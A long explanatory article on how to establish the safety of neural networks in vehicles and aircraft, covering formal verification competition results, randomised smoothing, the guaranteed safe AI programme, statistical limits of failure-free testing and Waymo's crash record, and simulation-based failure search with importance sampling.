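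The verifier also tests actual inputs as it splits. If the specification had been that the output never exceeds 0.9, no amount of splitting would have proved it, but testing x = 0.5 would have refuted it, because the output there is 1.

Dropping a branch early removes every combination of on and off nodes below it, so a tool can avoid checking the huge number of cases that a network allows in principle. The tool isn't guaranteed to find branches it can drop early, and since the problem is NP-complete, there are probably some networks for which no such shortcut works.

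Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a verifier sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it also always ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. A single pass of bound propagation is sound but incomplete, because its limits can be too loose to settle the question. Branch-and-bound on a ReLU network is complete if it can keep splitting until no node can switch. Reluplex, a 2017 solver, is also complete. It lets nodes break the ReLU rule temporarily, tries to repair them, and splits only on nodes that are hard to repair. Other complete tools give each switching node a variable that must be 0 or 1 and pass the problem to a general-purpose optimizer.

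A complete verification tool can still end without an answer if it has a deadline, because completeness assumes unlimited time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes a description of the French tool PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time".

### ACAS Xu

Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has about 13,000 parameters. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network the system uses. That network takes the other five measurements of the encounter as inputs and scores each possible advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

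Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with Reluplex. One forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Another requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved both for the networks they applied to. It refuted the property that, when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network will either repeat that advisory or report clear of conflict. It ran out of time on the property that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

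The competition now applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per check. Three tools settled all 186 checks, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the proofs.

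A refuted property does not always mean danger. One of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. A network that violates it advises an unnecessary turn, a nuisance that should be fixed but is unlikely to cause a collision.

These results are possible partly because each input has a meaning. An engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as a range of distances and angles, and the proof then covers every encounter in that range, including those that no tester thought of. With only five inputs, splitting the input space also takes little computation. Halving the range of every input produces 32 smaller regions, whereas doing the same for the 150,528 numbers in a colour image would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸.

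### What the 2026 competition proved

The competition's main track had 24 sets of checks, 3,373 in all. The winner settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. The organizers ran the tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost, and the winner used one with a single graphics processor. Its results on five of the sets show how uneven progress is:

| Networks | Parameters | Numbers per input | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
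|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO object detector | unclear | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Apart from ACAS Xu, all of these checks concern local robustness.

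The traffic-sign networks classify German road signs, and the best of them gets 96% of its test images right. Their weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, which suits small on-board computers. Each check allows every pixel value in an image to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. In none of the 45 checks could a tool prove that the network would read the sign correctly under all allowed changes. In 36 of them, α,β-CROWN found a change that made the network misread the sign, usually within a few seconds.

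The YOLO result looks much better, but the network is a cut-down version of a real detector, with a far smaller core and an input image only 52 pixels wide. The competition report gives its size as a range from 22,000 to 37 million parameters, which cannot be right for a single network. The property is also lenient, since it holds if the detector still finds the same object with enough confidence in at least one of its boxes. The report does not give the size of the allowed pixel changes.

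The winner proved all 18 checks on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, at its full original size. Fifteen took under half a minute each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. The checks cover changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image, but the report does not state how much the pixel values can change, which affects the difficulty of the proof more than the parameter count does. If the inputs barely change, most nodes cannot switch between active and inactive, and even a huge network behaves almost like a linear function.

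The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet 77 of their 200 checks remained undecided. Transformers contain operations that are harder than ReLU to enclose between straight lines. The designers had also removed the easy images, so the 62% success rate does not apply to images in general. Each number in the image could change by only 1/255 of its range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The networks classified only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.

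Another set of checks, MetaRoom, expresses the change as a camera movement, which is closer to what a robot or a car experiences. The winner proved 93 of 100 checks. The movements were rotations on the scale of a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, or shifts on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report on six networks trained this way to classify small photographs. One classified 84% of test images correctly, and provably did so for 66% when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, was right on 57% and provably right on 35% under changes of that size. Even with these networks and 1,000 seconds per image,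 the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 checks.

### When the proof and the running network disagree

Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which two the computer adds first. A graphics processor and a flight computer may add the same numbers in a different order, and so get slightly different outputs from the same weights.

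In earlier competitions, the organizers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a tiny margin. One tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with an input just outside the permitted region, and both would count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to meet the conditions exactly, and the organizers run it through a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input keeps its points, but its answer does not count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes results in close cases reproducible, but that they still depend on the software.

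For a vehicle, such a discrepancy could leave a gap in the safety argument. Engineers can close that gap with a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors, provided the vehicle does its arithmetic the same way. They can also require a safety margin wider than any rounding error.

Verifiers also have bugs. The organizers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks, at about a second each. The winner's 123 is the safer figure, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The designers of the transformer checks had also removed most images with known counterexamples, so an unsound tool could score well there undetected.

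### A guarantee from queries alone

Unlike all these tools, randomised smoothing doesn't require access to the network's weights, so it also works on a model whose vendor allows only queries. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the method's best-known guarantee in 2019.

The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and asks the model to classify them all. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. Moving the original image slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can change only gradually. If the leading answer has a share p of the votes, it stays in the lead for every change smaller than

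R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of the curve lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. On a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 99% give a radius of 0.58.

Nobody can measure p exactly, so the guarantee is statistical. If the network gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.95. Lowering the allowed chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the radius only to 0.88.

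The weak point is the small radius. A change of 0.95, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a colour image, is less than two thirds of one brightness step per number. If the change is confined to a patch 50 pixels square, the radius allows about three steps per number. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original model. To rely on it, a car would have to run its detector many times on every frame, and the detector would have to work well on noisy pictures.

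### Robustly wrong

Local robustness requires a network to give the same label to every input near a given image, but that label can be wrong. If a detector labels a crouching child as a bush, a proof of robustness shows that it will do the same for every similar picture. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a stricter version that also requires the label to be correct.

The stricter version works only for images that a person has already labelled, so it cannot be used on new frames from a car's camera.

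Even when the proven label is correct, the proof covers very little. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph can stay the same or move one step up or down, the region contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures, but they all show the same scene in the same light from the same angle. The proof does not cover the scene a second later, or the same scene with a sticker on a sign.

A radius can also be too large. On a distant speed-limit sign, a 3 and an 8 may differ by only a few pixels. A network whose output stayed the same under every change of that size would be extremely robust, but a car relying on it would sometimes drive at 80 where the limit is 30.

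### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more ambitious programme, "guaranteed safe AI", for proving claims about an AI system's effects on the world. It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the world model. The result might be a proof that covers every input, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

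Dalrymple and colleagues argue for this approach because tests cannot give high confidence without strong assumptions. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. This record supports a low failure rate only if conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such vehicles once they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, to err on the side of caution.

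Proofs that rely on a world model already exist on a small scale. One set of checks in the 2026 competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network, which serves as the world model, generates these images from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. The combined network has four meaningful inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 checks, 59 of them with a proof. The proofs do not cover real taxiways with features that the second network never generates, such as a puddle or a shadow.

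In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues similarly model a drone's mission. Their solver searches every permitted arrangement of obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits for one in which the mission fails. If it finds none, the mission is safe in all of them. This guarantee is much stronger than the evidence from a few hundred simulated missions, but it applies to an abstract drone that moves in steps through a bounded space.

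Critics of the larger programme doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to symbols and models rather than to the physical world, and that models accurate enough for strong guarantees about complex real situations are unattainable. Seshia, a co-author of the proposal, had already acknowledged the difficulty of modelling rush-hour traffic.

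Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They say that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalize in general, and suggest using several specifications or world models at once to allow for uncertainty. This helps if at least one candidate is roughly right or if they err in different directions, but not with a hazard that all of them leave out. The critics have the stronger case for open streets. The proposal is much more plausible for a taxiway, a warehouse or a fenced test site, where engineers can control what enters.

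### Do machine-written proofs change this?

AI systems now write very large mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step, and they also write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University, one of whom helps organize the competition, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It settled 3,108 checks and came second in 2026, and the organizers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

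Today, when a verifier reports that a property holds, its users mostly have to trust the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require a proof with every answer. A small, well-tested checker could then confirm the result, and it would no longer matter whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier, or whether it had bugs.

Better provers will probably also settle some of the checks that are now undecided. They cannot prove the 36 traffic-sign properties that α,β-CROWN refuted, because those properties are false. Satisfying them would take a better network. For tasks with a clear specification, AI might make the network unnecessary by writing an ordinary program and a proof that it is correct. Aircraft collision avoidance is a plausible candidate.

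For a pedestrian detector, the obstacle is still the specification. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but not that the definition of a pedestrian includes someone pushing a bicycle or that the model of the street includes black ice. AI could draft these definitions too, and search them for omissions for longer than a person would. But only observations of real streets can show whether a draft matches them.

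## How much can failure-free testing show?

A pedestrian detector has no formal specification, but testers can still count how often a car that relies on it fails. If they see no failures, they can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. This works well for failures that occur once in thousands of trials. Demonstrating the much lower rates that airliners need would take longer than any project lasts, and every method of shortening the testing relies on confidence from a source other than the test.

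### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent of each other. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, a tester can ask how high p could be before such a clean run became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, the answer comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all 3,000 independent test scenes, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about one in a thousand.

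The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing n scenes without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test. If the system fails once, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4,700 scenes instead of 3,000 to support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

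The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system meets the airliner limit of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, describes a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see a failure.

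Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would equal centuries of operation. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

Failure-free testing can support modest claims. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000.

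### Even odds of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They first took a flat prior, which treats every possible rate λ as equally likely before the test. At rate λ, the chance of n hours without failure is e^(−λn). Scaling this so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the updated belief, n e^(−λn). The chance of surviving t more hours is then the average of e^(−λt) over that belief:

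∫ n e^(−λn) e^(−λt) dλ = n/(n + t), with λ running from zero to infinity.

When t equals n, the result is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another 10,000 hours is 9%, and its chance of running for another billion is about one in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. So they asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system had an even chance of running a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the engineer must already have put that chance at 45.8%, so the test raised it by about four percentage points.

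### What driverless cars have shown so far

Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover. If nobody died in that time, the test would show only that the cars were no deadlier than the average driver.

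Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. At the 2025 death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 68 deaths in 6.2 billion miles. A fleet 20% safer would cause about 54, but human drivers would have a total that low about one time in twenty by chance.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing an injury rate takes fewer miles. In later testimony, RAND gave the 2015 injury rate as 78 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. Driving 3.8 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a vehicle matches that injury rate.

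Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has now driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes the difference between its crashes and those of human drivers over the same distance, regardless of fault. Working back from those differences gives these approximate totals:

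| Severity of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Luck cannot explain any of these reductions. For three observed crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number over that distance is about 7.8, less than a seventh of the human benchmark of 58. The conclusion about serious crashes would therefore fail only if that benchmark were more than seven times too high.

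Benchmarks are sometimes wrong, but apparently not by that much. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a study of one fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the fleet drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After its commercial launch, it moved into busier areas, and the appropriate human benchmark rose to more than 30% above the average. Using the county average throughout would have overstated the fleet's safety relative to human drivers during early testing and understated it after the launch.

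Scanlon and colleagues all work for Waymo, so outside studies matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million of the company's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own figures show a larger reduction for injuries. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, adds that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

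Nobody can make the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough crash and mileage data for a rigorous analysis.

Waymo's 271 million miles don't settle whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. If there had been no deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, equal to the human rate. One death would raise the bound to 1.75, and two would raise it to 2.3. The national average also includes rural highways, where crashes kill more people per mile, so a fair benchmark for city streets would be lower, and showing that Waymo beats it would take even more driving.

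This may change fairly soon. The bound would fall to the national rate after about 430 million miles with one death on record, or about 570 million with two. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could cover either distance by the end of 2027. The stricter target of one death per billion miles would take 3 billion miles without a death, or about thirteen more years at that pace.

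Splitting the data by area leaves less evidence for each one. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver covering its Atlanta miles up to March would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death, while Waymo had none. But an average driver would also have no such crashes over that distance 30% of the time. The Atlanta figure is therefore almost no evidence by itself, although the total for all five areas is strong evidence.

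These figures describe a whole car, including its maps, several kinds of sensor and any conventional safety mechanisms. They do not measure how often the pedestrian detector fails, because the rest of the car may compensate for its failures.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule of three applies only if the test sample matches the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in use. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in ten when it snows, and 2% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in snow. Its overall miss rate is then at least one in 500, but 3,000 dry-weather scenes without a miss would appear to put the rate below one in 1,000. Waymo's record is limited in a similar way because its cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

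A way to convert results from one environment to another would solve the problem, but Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to do this for software, or even how to measure how demanding an environment is. The problem is worse for autonomous systems. IDA, a US defence research organisation, points out that they may face situations significantly different from any that testers tried, and concludes that normal testing cannot cover every context in which they must make decisions.

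The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 3,000 frames during a five-minute wait behind a bus, but they amount to little more than one trial. Counting frames instead of encounters can make a test seem much larger than it is.

The bound of 3/n also assumes that every failure is noticed. If only half are, it doubles to 6/n. Crashes are easy to recognise but rare. Detectors miss pedestrians more often, but finding those misses requires comparing the detector's output with what was really there, because there is no crash report if the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb in time. Butler and Finelli observed that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

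The system must stay the same while failure-free hours are counted. If engineers repair a fault or retrain the model, the earlier hours came from a different system. The repair may have introduced a worse fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Waymo's miles span many software versions, so they are better evidence of the company's record of producing safe versions than of the safety of the version now on the road.

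Engineers use reliability growth models to try to get some credit for earlier testing, by projecting how reliability will improve as they remove faults. The improvement slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a military-style command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose 3.6 times between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli studied another program, whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. They projected that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

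Finally, the world has to stay the same, but Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers might grow more aggressive around autonomous cars.

### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. In the conservative version, engineers state only one or two beliefs, consider every prior consistent with them, and report the result for the least favourable prior.

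*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines claims about a system's probability of failure that an expert holds with a stated level of confidence. If the expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, the least favourable prior assigns the remaining 1% to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then just over 1%, about 1,000 times the claimed limit.

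Testing helps because a system that always fails would not survive one trial. Take the simplest case, in which an engineer has confidence c that the system contains no dangerous fault and will never fail. Otherwise it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

[c + (1 − c)e^(−λ(n + t))] / [c + (1 − c)e^(−λn)].

The engineer then looks for the λ that makes this as small as possible. A high rate would probably have revealed itself during the test, and a very low one is unlikely to cause trouble soon, so the worst rate lies in between. The results are much better than even odds if the initial confidence is high:

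| Confidence before the test | Another n hours | Another 10n hours | Any length of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% | 10% |

Each entry is the lowest chance of survival consistent with the stated confidence. In the top row, the engineer could have claimed 90% without any testing. The test raises that figure by seven percentage points for the next n hours but does not raise it for the indefinite future.

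Bishop, Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo developed this into an argument for releasing autonomous vehicles gradually, which they call bootstrapping. An operator starts by running a few cars for a short period, so that the worst-case chance of an accident is acceptably low. If no accident occurs, the longer record justifies a longer period or a larger fleet, and the process repeats. This limits the risk at each stage while evidence accumulates, so it is a better guide to a cautious launch than requiring billions of test miles beforehand. It does not prove in advance that the cars meet their final target.

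Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on accumulated driving in this way because, he argues, the real world presents a "heavy tail" of surprises, each very rare but together common enough to matter. If there were 10,000 kinds of surprise, each causing a crash once in 10 billion miles, together they would cause one crash per million miles. An operator who found and fixed one would remove only a ten-thousandth of the problem, and could infer little about the surprises still to come from an early period without crashes. Conventional software has a similar tail. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only once in about 5,000 years of running.

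The objection is to the initial confidence, not the mathematics, which already allows for the least favourable failure rate. If rare surprises are that numerous, nobody should start out 90% sure that a car has no dangerous fault, and the lower rows of the table apply.

For conventional software, that confidence can come from simple code, requirements that engineers can trace, and a record of success with similar systems, but even a good record gives limited support. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded k times out of k, someone who began with no opinion should put the probability of success next time at (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. "Success" here means that each earlier system achieved the required failure rate, which is usually as hard to establish as it is for the new system.

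Initial confidence is harder to justify for a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand the workings of such a model well enough. For a small network like those in ACAS Xu, proofs that cover whole classes of encounter could justify some initial confidence. For a camera-based detector, the claim that it never fails is false. An engineer could make a weaker claim, such as 90% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, but the evidence for that would have to come largely from testing, and the same tests cannot be used both to justify the initial confidence and to increase it.

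High scores on ordinary benchmarks do not show that a model is reliable either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading general-purpose models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. For the weakest of the 18, the rate of succeeding at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the rate of succeeding every time.

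Part of the drop again follows from (1 − p)ⁿ, since a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the figures are not failure rates for normal use. They also did not test the specialised detectors that cars use. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped far less than it did with text. An engineer who based initial confidence on a general model's 97% score would be applying that score to the kind of task on which these models are least consistent.

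## Can a search for failures do better than random testing?

Most runs in random testing cover situations that the system handles well. A search uses the result of each run to choose the next one, so it can reach a rare failure in hundreds of runs instead of millions. It needs a simulator, because testers cannot steer real traffic towards a crash. The failures it finds do not by themselves show how often the system fails.

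### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three tasks for testers who can run a system but do not reason about its internals. Falsification looks for any failure. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system fails.

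Testers begin with a safety property, such as "two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other". They also list the disturbances, the things that chance controls in the simulation, such as gusts, sensor errors and a pedestrian's pace. A disturbance model gives the probability of each one. The search also needs a score for how close each run came to a failure, because it should continue from a run that avoided a collision by two metres rather than one that avoided it by two hundred.

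Falsification can work without the disturbance model, but it may then return useless examples. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, mention an oncoming car that swerves into the system's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so it reveals little about the system. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the central difficulty as finding scenarios that expose failures but could actually happen.

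### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. An ordinary simulation draws the disturbances at random at every time step, but here a reinforcement-learning program chooses them, using a reward to learn which choices lead to likely failures.

At each step, the reward is the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance. A disturbance with a probability of 0.1 subtracts 2.3 points, and one with a probability of 0.001 subtracts 6.9, so a single violent push lowers the total as much as three mild ones. The program also loses points in proportion to the miss distance if the run ends without a failure, and it may get a bonus if the run ends in one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is the most probable.

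Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences of disturbances it has tried as a branching tree. On each run, it follows the branches with the highest average reward, after adding a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new branch and chooses the remaining disturbances at random. It then uses the run's total reward to update the averages along the path.

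Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X that tells airline pilots to climb, descend or level off. The FAA supplied the software in compiled form, with its internal state hidden. The search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random numbers, which determined how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The team drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a model based on US radar data and searched each one with 2,000 runs. They found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

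The search chose the pilots' behaviour, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In about six million randomly sampled encounters, a version of ACAS Xa had 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000. Many of the failures the search found also required strange flying, such as manoeuvring hard against the advisory for five seconds before obeying it. Lee and colleagues thought some of these were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft.

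Searches with three aircraft were more useful. They found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, including some in which all three aircraft received the same instruction to climb and so gained no vertical separation. The cause was that the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

The method can also compare two systems by looking for encounters in which one fails and the other does not. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which ACAS Xa failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and 39 on which only TCAS failed. ACAS Xa was safer overall, but the 28 paths showed its designers where they had made it worse, for instance by delaying alerts to reduce unnecessary ones.

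### A commercial truck

Most early studies of driving used simple planners that crash fairly easily. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck planner. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. A standard simple driver model crashed in 40% of random tests, while the commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 random tests.

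After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. Most of the collisions followed similar patterns, a problem known as mode collapse. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, starts with 500 random noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, and trains a generative model to produce more like them. It then repeats the process with the new sequences. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and their noise sequences were far more probable. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues blamed the planner for the other five.

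An engineer looking for faults to fix would prefer those five to hundreds of nearly identical crashes. Neither percentage shows how often the truck would crash on a road. The noise model was an upper limit that a sensor might have to meet, not a measurement of the truck's sensors.

### From failures to a failure rate

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability p is to run N random simulations and divide the number of failures by N. The number of failures will be about Np, with a typical scatter of √(Np), so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, getting that many failures takes about 100 million runs.

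The truck simulations took about 47 seconds each on a rented machine that cost $1.20 an hour. At that rate, 100 million runs would take 150 years of machine time and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could afford this and could finish sooner by using many machines at once. Measuring a one-in-a-billion failure the same way would cost a thousand times more.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. The estimate is

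P = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the set of disturbances in run i, and F(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The disturbance model gives xᵢ the probability p(xᵢ), but the testers draw it from another distribution, the proposal, which gives it the probability q(xᵢ). The symbol Σ means the sum over all N runs. If the proposal makes a certain icy road 100 times more common than it really is, each crash on that road counts as one hundredth of a crash.

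Suppose a car's errors in judging the distance to the vehicle ahead follow a bell curve. If it overestimates the distance by four standard deviations or more, it brakes too late and crashes. This has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a 10% error. If the testers move the centre of the bell curve to four standard deviations, half of the runs end in a crash, and about 450 runs are enough. For a crash that requires an error of six standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in a billion, a similar shift reduces the number of runs needed from 100 billion to about 700.

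### How a proposal can miss a failure

The savings depend on knowing where the failures are. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a proposal distribution that misses one group of failures can give a badly wrong answer with no sign of error.

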